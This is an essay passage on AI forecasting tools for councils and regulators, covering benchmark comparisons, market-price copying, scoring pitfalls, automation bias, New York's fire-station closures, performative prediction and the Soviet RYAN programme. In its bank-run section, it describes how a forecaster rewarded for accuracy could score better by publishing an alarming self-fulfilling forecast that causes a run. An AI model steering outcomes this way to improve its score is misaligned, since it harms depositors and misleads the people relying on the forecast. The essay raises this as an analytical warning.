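Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the announcement later that month. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections are specific. The superforecasters answered a single set of questions in July 2024, working mostly alone and with little chance to update their forecasts. Good Judgment normally has them work in teams, which research has found makes forecasts more accurate. The company also pointed out that some "market questions", such as whether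 July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, could be answered from a database.

An earlier post, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, pointed out that ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but most of those with known outcomes are short-range. These objections show that the comparison is imperfect, but not that superforecasters working in teams would still win.

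The Institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December. The best recent evidence comes from Metaculus, which gives ten professional forecasters and many AI systems the same questions and hides the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems. Metaculus then compares the professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The AI team scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.3 in spring 2026.

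*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that the AI team scored −0.26 in the summer 2026 round, which is indistinguishable from a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.1, so a council that buys an ordinary forecasting bot shouldn't expect the accuracy of the best ones.

Some sceptics have changed their minds. De Neufville wrote that LLMs could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but a year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), thought they were close. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus results support the new view.

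### Copying the market price

An AI system can do well on market questions without doing much forecasting. On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, entrants can see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 submitted exactly that price on 26 of 122 questions, and that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. Copying the market price is a sensible way to get a good score, but it won't help a council that needs a forecast about its river when no market covers the question.

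*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, compared 527 sets of forecasts with market prices. It found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate, after allowing for the number of tests. Dominus describes this as losing to the price forecasters "were handed", but the test uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate than the one they saw.

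A fairer comparison uses the older price. Copying it would have earned 70.9 points on ForecastBench's index, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points more than this and Cassi's system 5.7 points more, so the best forecasters seem to improve on the market price. The evidence for the superforecasters is limited, though, because only 57 of their market questions had known outcomes.

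Dominus also shows how heavily weaker systems depend on the market price. ForecastBench runs some basic models that can't search the news. Without the market price, they scored 51.5, barely better than answering 50% every time. With the price, they scored 68.1, still less than they would have scored by copying it.

In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), the leading AI systems matched the market when they could search the news, but every system trailed it when they could not. That test used past events, however, and Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* how such tests can leak the answers. For example, if a question written in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to 100, and its outcome is already known, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Search engines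 can also leak answers by returning pages that were updated after their listed dates.

The Financial Times compared an AI forecaster with the market on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI did as well as the market and, by its own explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. A system that follows market prices will also repeat their errors. Le (2026) studied 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that prices in political markets tend to be too close to 50%.

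### A good average and a missed flood

Average scores can hide the one mistake that matters. Suppose two forecasters each answer 200 questions, and only one question concerns a costly event, a flood that will do 20 million of damage if the barriers stay in storage. Forecaster A gives the flood a 40% chance and Forecaster B gives it 2%. The flood happens, so their squared errors on that question are 0.36 and 0.96. On the other 199 questions, A's squared error averages 0.100 and B's averages 0.096:

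A's Brier score = (199 × 0.100 + 0.36) / 200 = 0.1013

B's Brier score = (199 × 0.096 + 0.96) / 200 = 0.1003

B scores slightly better. But only A's forecast is above the council's 5% threshold, so a council that follows A spends 1 million on barriers, while one that follows B loses 20 million.

One flood doesn't prove that A is the better flood forecaster either, because A may forecast 40% every spring. The council would have to compare the two forecasters' flood predictions over many years. If the yearly risk is 10%, the chance of a decade without floods is 35%, and if the risk is 2%, the chance is 82%. Ten years without a flood are therefore only 2.3 times as likely if the lower estimate is right, which is weak evidence for leaving the barriers in storage.

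Simulations can help make up for the shortage of disasters to test forecasts on. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) had 24 LLMs forecast events in computer games and a disease model. They ran each simulation 1,000 times from the same starting point to get a good estimate of each event's true probability. In a city-building game, 940 events had true probabilities of 5% or less, averaging 1.5%. Every model's average forecast for these events was too high, ranging from 5% to 30%.

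Some of these mistakes barely change the Brier score. Forecasting 6% when the true chance is 1.5% adds 0.045², or about 0.002, to the expected score, but it would lead the council to pay for the barriers every year instead of leaving them in storage. Lee and colleagues scored rare events with a different measure, which penalises errors in probabilities near zero more heavily.

The council can't simply lower every AI forecast, because some are already too low. When models had to forecast quantities far ahead in a strategy game, they set the upper end of the range too low. The outcome exceeded their 75th percentile 56% of the time, when it should have done so 25% of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same fault in forecasts of historical measles cases in the United States. The models had little time to reason, and more capable ones overestimated rare events by less, so the best current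 systems may do better.

Rankings can also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2023 who must answer many questions about American politics in 2025. A cautious forecaster allows for either party winning the presidency, while a reckless one picks a winner, makes every other forecast as if that result were certain, and has about a 50% chance of an outstanding score. If twenty developers gamble like this, about ten of them will get outstanding scores, and a council that buys the top-ranked system may well buy one of theirs.

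Two systems with similar scores can also err for different reasons. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained LLMs with five different scoring rules. Some of the models were about equally accurate overall but differed in how much of their error came from bias, noise and missing information.

### Forecasts that nobody can check in time

Many public decisions depend on events decades away. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, two AI systems gave a 7% and an 8.8% chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could share a mistake, and nobody will know before 2040. A council planning a permanent flood wall has the same problem, because it will build the wall long before it can check a 30-year forecast.

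A good forecasting record in most subjects may not carry over to a subject that is changing quickly. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics before the year ended, and AI solved one within months. Events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, so this case alone proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to explain by chance.

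### What would happen under each option

A decision needs a separate forecast for each option, but most tests ask only what will happen. Suppose the AI forecaster gives a 3% chance that a flood will damage the town this spring. The council sees that 3% is below its 5% threshold and leaves the barriers in storage. But the forecaster expected the council to put them up with probability 70%, in which case there would be no damage, and put the chance of damage without barriers at 10%:

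chance of damage = 0.7 × 0% + 0.3 × 10% = 3%

The forecast was correct, but it led the council to the wrong decision because the council hadn't asked how likely damage was if the barriers stayed in storage.

A forecast of the damage if barriers go up can still mislead the council. Suppose the town has always put up barriers in years of deep snow, and damage followed in 6% of the years with barriers and 2% of the years without. Someone who learns only that the barriers are going up should expect more damage, since it is probably a snowy year. This conditional forecast is accurate, but it doesn't mean that barriers cause damage. To decide whether to put them up, the council needs a causal forecast, which compares what would happen with and without barriers in the same year.

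Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025. Lee and colleagues later told LLMs a true fact about the future of a simulated world and asked them to revise their forecasts. When the fact mattered, the models usually revised in the right direction, but the size of the revisions was so far off that the forecasts were on average no more accurate than before.

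Causal forecasts are hard to score in the real world, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other option. In the disease model, Lee and colleagues could run the same epidemic with and without a vaccination campaign. All 23 LLMs did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable LLMs tended to do better. But in the runs without vaccination, only 7 of 24 LLMs beat a simple set of textbook equations. If the town already has an engineer's model of the river, the council should compare the LLM with that model as well as with guessing.

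### When people follow wrong advice

A wrong forecast can do more damage when nobody notices the error. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it with students who watched gauges in a simulated flight. The gauges were always right. Some students also had a computer that was meant to alert them to problems but sometimes missed them. Students without the computer caught 97% of the problems it missed, while students with it caught 59%. When the computer gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, most students followed it.

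Expertise makes people less likely to follow wrong AI advice but doesn't fully protect them. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Training people to use AI may not be enough to protect them from its errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had received such training diagnosed written cases with help from an LLM. Those who received correct advice throughout scored about 85%, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73%.

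Studies of public officials are more encouraging. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran experiments in the Netherlands, including one with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. The civil servants may have been unusually wary of algorithms because they took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud.

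A software fault gave staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, although nobody had told them about the fault. The staff could also talk to the caller and read the family's records, whereas a councillor who receives only a number has nothing to compare it with.

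### Ignoring good advice

People also reject good advice. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, and doctors with only their usual references scored 74%. GPT-4 on its own scored about 90%. The doctors with access to GPT-4 missed most of the improvement it could have given them, perhaps because they used it like a search engine or preferred their own first impressions.

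In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Adding the AI tended to help when people were the better partner, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains.

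Keeping a human in charge of the final decision is therefore a safeguard if that person knows something the AI doesn't and can tell when it matters, but it can do harm if they overrule good forecasts at random.

Users sometimes reject a forecast for a suspiciously convenient reason. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two systems about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause its author supports. They gave 1% and 2.2%. The author decided that the question was too unusual for AI forecasters to answer well, and admitted that this looked bad in an essay about other people's reluctance to trust them. The objection may well be right, but anyone can raise it against any forecast they dislike. A council would do better to decide, before it sees any answers, which kinds of question it trusts the tool on.

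### Losing the ability to check

People who rely on a tool may get worse at doing the task without it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted the system and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

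Better tools could make this problem worse. If an AI forecaster makes a serious mistake every other year, the town's engineer gets regular practice at catching them, but if it makes one every 30 years, the first one the engineer sees may be the one that floods the town. The engineer could stay in practice by writing down a forecast each spring before looking at the AI's.

### The fire stations New York closed

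New York City's use of computer models in the 1970s shows how a narrow measure can come to guide a much larger decision. In 1968 Mayor John Lindsay brought in RAND to apply to city government the methods it had developed for the American military. Fires and false alarms had risen steeply, and John O'Hagan, the fire chief, was keen to modernise his department. RAND's analysts first worked on practical problems such as how many engines to send to an alarm that was probably false. As the city ran short of money, officials also used the models to decide which fire companies (crews that each operate an engine or ladder truck) they could do without.

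The analysts would have liked to forecast deaths and damage, but they had no reliable way to estimate how these depended on the number of fire companies. They measured how long engines took to reach a fire instead. Firefighters timed their journeys with stopwatches, and the analysts derived formulas from the results. One of them, known as the square-root law, estimates the average distance from a fire to the nearest available company:

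average distance = constant × √(area / number of available companies)

If a district has ten fire companies and all are free, closing one raises the average distance to a fire by a factor of √(10/9), or about 5%, which seems small relative to the saving. But when the district most needs help, with six of the ten companies out fighting other fires, closing one of the remaining four raises the distance by a factor of √(4/3), or about 15%.

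The square-root law can take busy companies into account, but according to the journalist Joe Flood's *The Fires* (2010), the model used to choose closures assumed that companies were always in their stations and ready to leave. This was nearly true in quiet parts of the city, but in the South Bronx every company in a neighbourhood could be out at once. Flood also criticises the analysts for concluding from the stopwatch data that traffic had little effect on the engines' speed.

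Travel time also made poor districts look well protected. Many old, crowded neighbourhoods had several fire stations close together, so their average travel times were short. A model comparing travel times would rate them as able to spare a company, but they had so many companies partly because they had so many fires. Travel time did not measure how quickly a fire would spread through an old tenement, how exhausted the crews were, or where a family would live after losing its home.

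In 1972 the city began closing fire companies and moving others, and it closed more in the following years, particularly during its 1975 financial crisis. Flood reports that when the models' results pointed to stations in politically influential neighbourhoods, O'Hagan had the analysts look for alternatives. Officials could therefore use the models to justify closures in places that had little power to resist, while setting aside results that would have caused them trouble.

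Residents who objected had to challenge a technical analysis that few of them could examine. In 1974 some sued in federal court, claiming that a round of closures discriminated against black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. The city said it had chosen the closures by a rational method, and in *Towns v. Beame* the court declined to stop them. A method can leave out what matters most to the people it affects even if nobody intended it to discriminate.

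Flood calculates that seven census tracts in the Bronx lost more than 97% of their buildings to fire and abandonment between 1970 and 1980. How much of this the closures caused is still in dispute. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace argue in *A Plague on Your Houses* (1998) that the closures played a central role. In their account, slower and smaller responses let fires spread, and displaced families then crowded into nearby districts, which began to burn too.

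Other explanations for the fires don't involve the models. The number of fires was rising well before 1972. Banks had stopped lending in these neighbourhoods, and landlords had stopped maintaining their buildings. Bench Ansfield's *Born in Flames* (2025) emphasises landlords who had their own buildings burned for the insurance money. Flood replies that investigators attributed only a small share of the fires to arson, but investigators did not examine every fire. RAND's analysts also regarded their work as a success, and one of their papers on moving fire companies won a leading prize in operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations run.

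The city would probably have closed some fire companies in 1975 whatever the models showed, because it was nearly bankrupt. Poverty and abandonment would have caused many fires even with every station open. The models' most plausible contribution was to make closures in the busiest districts look less harmful than they were. Nobody can say with confidence how many buildings would have survived if the city had made its cuts elsewhere.

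The analysts first used travel time as a substitute for what the department cared about, but it gradually became the goal because they could calculate it. Something similar happened in banks when traders managed the reported value-at-risk instead of the possible loss. An AI forecaster could cause the same problem for a council. If it forecasts damage to buildings, the council may end up debating property prices, and a plan that protects expensive houses will look better than one that protects more people in cheap ones. Asking for a forecast of how many people would have to leave their homes might change the ranking of the plans.

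The model also made it harder to say who had decided. O'Hagan could point to the analysis, the analysts could reply that they only advised, and the mayor could cite both. AI advice also involves the company that built the tool and perhaps another that supplied the LLM. If the council leaves the barriers in storage because of a 4% forecast and a flood comes, everyone involved can blame someone else. The council can prevent some of this blame-shifting by recording who chose the question, what the forecast leaves out and who accepted the omission. If the tool covers damage to the high street but not to Mill Lane, a named councillor should have to explain why.

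## Forecasts that change what they forecast

An accurate, complete forecast can still do harm if people's reactions to it change the outcome. Flood damage depends on whether the council puts up barriers after reading the forecast, even though the forecast can't affect how high the river rises. A forecast that a bank may fail can help cause the failure if customers read it and withdraw their money.

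### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A performative prediction changes the probability of what it predicts, because people act on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely, so the forecast is self-fulfilling. Traffic forecasts can be self-defeating. If an app predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and make it busy.

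In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, recount the partial answer that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon found in the 1950s. They wrote the outcome as a function of the published forecast:

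outcome = R(forecast)

The function R gives the outcome that results when people respond to a published forecast. A forecast comes true if R returns the forecast itself. If forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then at least one such forecast exists. This is because the graph of R is an unbroken line from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal where forecast and outcome are equal.

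Outcomes can jump when people act only if a forecast passes a threshold. Suppose flood damage has a 10% chance without barriers and no chance with them, and the council puts up barriers only if the forecast chance of damage exceeds 5%. The forecaster then can't publish a correct number, because any forecast above 5% leads to barriers and no damage, while any forecast of 5% or less leads to no barriers and a 10% chance of damage.

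### Two correct forecasts for the same bank

In other cases, more than one forecast would be correct. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if its customers stay calm. Forecasts of up to 10% don't alarm them. Above that, each extra percentage point makes more customers withdraw their money and adds 1.7 points to the chance of failure. A forecast of 60% or more causes a full run, which gives the bank a 90% chance of failing.

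| Published chance of failure | Actual chance after customers respond |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 15% | 13.5% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 40% | 56% |
| 90% | 90% |

An AI forecaster that published a 5% chance of failure would be right, and so would one that published 90%. If each covered a hundred banks like this one, both would have excellent records, but about five banks would fail in the first group and about 90 in the second.

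A forecast of about 17% would also come true, but only if the forecaster hit it exactly. A forecaster that started at 20% and kept adjusting to match the results would publish 22%, 25%, 31%, 41%, 58%, 86% and finally 90%. One that started at 15% would drift down to 5%.

The Brier score isn't a sound basis for choosing which forecast to publish. A correct forecast of p has an expected score of p × (1 − p), which is 0.05 for the calm forecast and 0.09 for the alarming one. Lower scores are better, so in this case the calm forecast has both the better score and the better outcome. But if the two correct forecasts were 30% and 97%, the scores would be 0.21 and 0.03, and a forecaster rewarded for accuracy would score better by publishing the 97% forecast and causing the run.

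The choice therefore depends on which outcome people want, but the forecaster still can't publish just any reassuring number. If the bank had already lost its customers' money and had a 60% chance of failing even if they stayed calm, a forecast of 5% would be false, and the customers who believed it would be the last to withdraw their money.

### Models that learn from their own effects

Perdomo and colleagues extended the idea from one forecast to a forecasting model. Developers normally assume that a model can't affect the data it predicts. In their framework, the distribution of the data, D(θ), depends on θ, the settings of the model in use. A model is stable if no other settings would better predict the data that result from using it. It is optimal if switching to another model would not lower the error once people had responded to the new one.

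The stable forecast and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error can differ even in a simple case. Suppose a model forecasts an event with probability ½ + θ, and the event then happens with probability ½ + μ + εθ, where ε measures how strongly people respond to the forecast. The stable forecast has θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the one with the lowest expected error has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable forecast is 75%, and the event happens 75% of the time. The forecast with the lowest expected error is 83%, although the event then happens only 77% of the time. Exaggerating lowers the expected error because it makes the event more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

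Developers often retrain a model when its data change. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people respond weakly enough to its forecasts and the measure of error meets certain conditions. In simple cases like this one, the response is weak enough if moving the forecast by one point moves the outcome by less than one point. The bank's customers respond too strongly to meet this condition, because over much of the range a one-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by 1.7 points.

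A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data give no reason to change the model even if a better one exists. When the forecaster publishes 90% and nine in ten of the banks fail, the results give no reason to change the forecast.

More recent results extend this worry. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) concludes that methods that keep a forecaster calibrated as results arrive naturally lead to stability, not optimality. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a wide class of learning methods converges to stability no matter how people respond to the predictions.

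*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) also studies random mixtures of models, which may be the solution when no single forecast is stable. The council's mixture could publish a number just below 5% half the time and just above 5% the other half. The barriers would go up in half the years, so damage would occur 5% of the time on average, as forecast. But which years had barriers would be random, so the forecasts would not help the council.

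### How AI could strengthen the effect

An AI forecaster in a banking app could show millions of customers the same forecast about their bank at the same time, whereas a human analyst's report might reach a few hundred clients over several days. The customers' AI agents could move their money before the customers read the forecast. Other AI systems might then treat the forecast, or the withdrawals it caused, as new evidence that the bank was in trouble.

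Prediction markets already show how fast such reactions can be. At a conference in May 2026, the investor and MIT research fellow Paul Kedrosky described markets on which words an official would use at a press conference (Atlanta Fed, *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?*, 2026). He said a newspaper had reported that betting against every listed word had been profitable. Within about two hours, he said, traders' AI-written programs had rushed to place the same bets, which eliminated the profit and made the report out of date.

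Kedrosky also described a simulation of AI traders that monitor the whole market and adapt to it. Once they made up about 6% of the market, their behaviour converged and one crisis followed another. Kedrosky called the work experimental and gave too little detail for anyone to check the figure.

The finance professor Thierry Foucault was less sure that AI would make investors herd, or all trade the same way. Firms using the same algorithm on different data may reach different conclusions, and one online marketplace sells more than 4,000 datasets. But Foucault added that trading algorithms produce the market data that other algorithms learn from, which could make those algorithms more alike.

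Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, tried to measure the danger. In their model, each loss causes a further loss equal to a fraction, r, of the first, much as in the selling spiral that banks' shared risk limits can cause. The total loss is 1/(1 − r) times the original one. If r is 0.25, for example, a loss of 100 causes another 25, then about 6, and so on, for a total of about 133. The fraction rises with the share of investors who use AI, the similarity of their signals and the effect of predictions on the values they predict. If predictions have no such effect, similar signals make prices more volatile but don't multiply losses.

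Meng and Chen used records of American institutional investors from 2013 to 2024 to estimate that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. The estimate of feedback is the weakest part because they inferred it from how long prices stayed away from underlying values, and prices can do this for many reasons unrelated to AI. They accept that a causal estimate would need an outside event that disrupted AI predictions.

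### Simulated runs on an investment fund

Different kinds of AI can respond to the same conditions in opposite ways. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Central Bank, had AI agents play investors deciding whether to take their money out of a fund. The fund fails whatever they do if the economy is weak enough, and survives even if everyone leaves when the economy is strong enough. In between, theory allows two outcomes, as with the bank: everyone stays and the fund survives, or everyone leaves and it fails.

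The agents that used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most, all withdrew, even when the economy was strong. Anand and colleagues explain this by the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat which has sat on a hot stove won't sit on a cold one either. Suppose staying pays 1.10 in 95% of periods and nothing in the rest, while leaving always pays 1.00. Staying pays more on average, at 1.045. But if an agent gets nothing in one of its first ten attempts at staying, its average for staying is only 0.99. It then always leaves, so it never gets the good results that would correct its estimate. About 40% of agents would have at least one failure in their first ten attempts.

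The other agents were LLMs, which reasoned from a written description of the situation. They never withdrew when the economy was strong. When it was in the middle range, some withdrew and others didn't, even though they were identical and had the same instructions, because they formed different beliefs about what the others would do. When Anand and colleagues gave each LLM its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, their beliefs became more alike and they took the same action. The same information had no effect on the Q-learning agents.

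The LLMs' agreement makes a fund more predictable but not necessarily safer, since they could all choose to withdraw. The study shows how AI investors might start a run, but it doesn't measure how much a published forecast of the fund's failure would contribute, because the agents weren't reacting to one. Anand and colleagues suggest that markets may need circuit breakers, which pause trading during a panic.

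### The Soviet index of power

In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, told the country's leaders that it could no longer assess the balance of power with the United States without a computer model. Many of the details come from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government released in redacted form in 2015.

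According to the review, the model went into use in 1979 and combined 40,000 weighted pieces of data. The data reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and state planners supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at a score of 60, though they preferred 70. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45, and they regarded 40 as the critical threshold. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, reportedly received the results every month.

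The KGB used a measure of strength to forecast an intention. Its analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became overwhelmingly superior. Because the American score was always 100, American growth lowered the Soviet score even if Soviet power had not declined. A country with a score of 60 would fall to 45 if American power grew by a third, whether or not American leaders wanted a war.

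The review could not establish how much the model influenced the Politburo and found no evidence of military plans based on it. It suggested that a scientific-looking number would have appealed to the leaders, nearly all of whom had trained as engineers. Soviet doctrine also held that whoever launched a massed nuclear strike first would gain an overwhelming advantage. A false forecast of an American attack could therefore have led to nuclear war.

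### Reports made to order

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told its senior officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. Under a programme called RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", they were to look for signs of a first strike. Possible signs included blood drives, unusual movements of money and full car parks at government buildings. From February 1983, KGB offices in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new.

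None of the officers who worked on these political reports in London believed an attack was imminent, according to the review, but they sent reports anyway. In March 1984, Moscow praised one about a local campaign for blood donors as especially interesting. The same month, the London office took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it as a top-priority cable. Its reports usually lacked context and specific sources, so Moscow had trouble seeing how weak they were.

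The review describes a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which the leaders' fear produced more reports, and the reports increased their fear. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, called it a vicious circle. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer quote his account that officers had to report alarming information even if they doubted it.

A long list of warning signs makes such a cycle likely. The final RYAN list had 292. If each had an independent 1% chance of appearing innocently in any two weeks, at least one would appear 95% of the time. A report of at least one sign is therefore almost as likely in peacetime as before an attack, and should barely change anyone's estimate. But suppose Moscow starts with a 5% estimate of the chance of attack and treats each report as five times more likely if an attack is coming than if it isn't. Its estimate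 rises to 21% after one report, 57% after two and 87% after three.

AI agents could repeat this mistake much faster. Suppose a worried council tells an agent to search every hour for signs of a flood, then gives the agent's findings to an AI forecaster. If the council doesn't mention that the agent was told to look for bad news, the forecaster may treat a long list of minor signs as a reason for alarm. The council might then order a wider search, which would find even more signs.

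### What historians dispute

The most serious claim about RYAN is that it helped bring the world close to nuclear war. In November 1983 NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought Soviet commanders may have seriously feared a real attack, but found it hard to judge how afraid they were.

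In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Miles argues that there was no near miss. Using archives from across the former Soviet bloc, Miles found no sign that its leaders thought the exercise might hide an attack or that they considered striking first. In 1981, Andropov had told the East German security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one. RYAN was still a research project in 1983, and its list of warning signs was not final until 1986. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the central decisions about RYAN had yet to be made. Miles also points out that much of the evidence for a near miss goes back to Gordievsky.

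Part of the disagreement may come from using one name for both the index of power and the list of warning signs. Miles gives good evidence that the list was unfinished, but the index could have been in use well before. *A Cold War Conundrum*, by the CIA historian Benjamin Fischer, reports that the KGB made an assessment in early 1981 using a computer program developed several years earlier.

In his later comments in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Fischer said that the Soviet leaders were nervous, "but not to the point of shaking in their boots", and that the fear of war was real even if the threat was not. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, and Schaefer and colleagues had no RYAN report from November 1983. There is good evidence that the programme rewarded alarming reports, but much weaker evidence that these reports nearly caused a war.

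The belief in a near miss may have made war less likely. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, notes that President Reagan sought a more stable relationship with Moscow partly because he believed there had been a Soviet war scare. If Miles is right that the danger was exaggerated, the exaggeration helped reduce the actual risk of war.

### Warnings that prevent disasters

A good warning can look like a mistake after people act on it. Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 60% chance of flood damage in each of ten snowy springs, which would be correct if the council left its flood barriers in storage. The council puts them up every time and there is no damage, so the forecaster's Brier score is 0.36. A rival that gave a 3% chance each time gets a better score of 0.001, since lower is better.

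A council that looked only at the scores would switch to the rival. The next snowy spring, it would leave the barriers in storage to save 1 million and face a 60% chance of losing 20 million. Self-fulfilling forecasts, by contrast, improve a forecaster's reputation. The system whose 90% forecasts cause bank runs looks far more reliable than the one whose warnings protected the town.

The millennium bug shows how hard it can be to judge a warning afterwards. Governments and companies spent vast sums correcting software that might have failed when the year changed to 2000, and little went wrong. The repairs prevented some failures, but countries that had prepared much less also had few serious problems. The small number of failures is therefore consistent with both a successful warning and an exaggerated one.

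The council can avoid some of this confusion by scoring forecasts of something its actions can't change, such as the height of the river. It can check those forecasts whether or not the barriers are up. There is no such simple check for bank runs, because much of what the forecaster has to predict is how customers will behave.

### Safer ways to publish a forecast

Separate forecasts for each policy can be correct even when no single forecast can be. Forecasts of 10% without barriers and 0% with them both remain correct whatever the council decides, but the council can check only the forecast for the option it chose.

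If the forecast is very close to the 5% threshold, the council could decide by coin toss. Putting up the barriers and leaving them in storage have almost the same expected cost at that point, so choosing at random adds little expense and gives an unbiased test of the forecasts. But collecting enough results would take many years, and a councillor might struggle to explain the method to people whose homes had flooded.

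Separate forecasts for each policy could also reveal a better option for the bank. The forecaster might give a 5% chance of failure if customers stay calm, 90% if they run, and 5% if the government guarantees their deposits. The guarantee changes how customers respond to the forecast by removing their reason to run. Without a guarantee, publishing the 90% figure could still cause a run, even if the forecaster states the condition.

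Delaying publication can give officials time to act. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which have no effect on events. A bank regulator could receive the forecast first and arrange an emergency loan before customers heard about the danger. But if the forecast leaked, customers might conclude that the regulator was hiding something worse, and well-connected customers would withdraw their money first. Delaying a flood forecast would be a mistake because residents need the time to prepare. Secrecy didn't make the Soviet index harmless, because the few people who saw it had the power to start a war.

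Forecasters can also state what response they have assumed. With a forecast of "5%, if no more than one customer in ten withdraws their money", the regulator can watch withdrawals and discard the forecast if they exceed that limit. An AI forecaster should also disclose which of its inputs came from other forecasts or from searches that its users ordered, so that someone could rerun the forecast without those inputs.

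The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board recommended giving leaders several possible explanations, each with two weights: how likely it is, and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 American analysts had dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda. Suppose they had given propaganda a 70% chance, with a harm of 5 if they wrongly rejected it, and given the explanation that the Soviets really feared war a 10% chance, with a harm of 100. The expected harm from rejecting propaganda would have been 3.5, and from rejecting real fear 10, so the less likely explanation would have deserved more precaution. During Able Archer, the American officers in charge saw signs of the Soviet alert and chose not to respond. The board judged that they were right but had acted on instinct, because nobody had told them what such an alert might mean.

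## Better decisions by harmful groups

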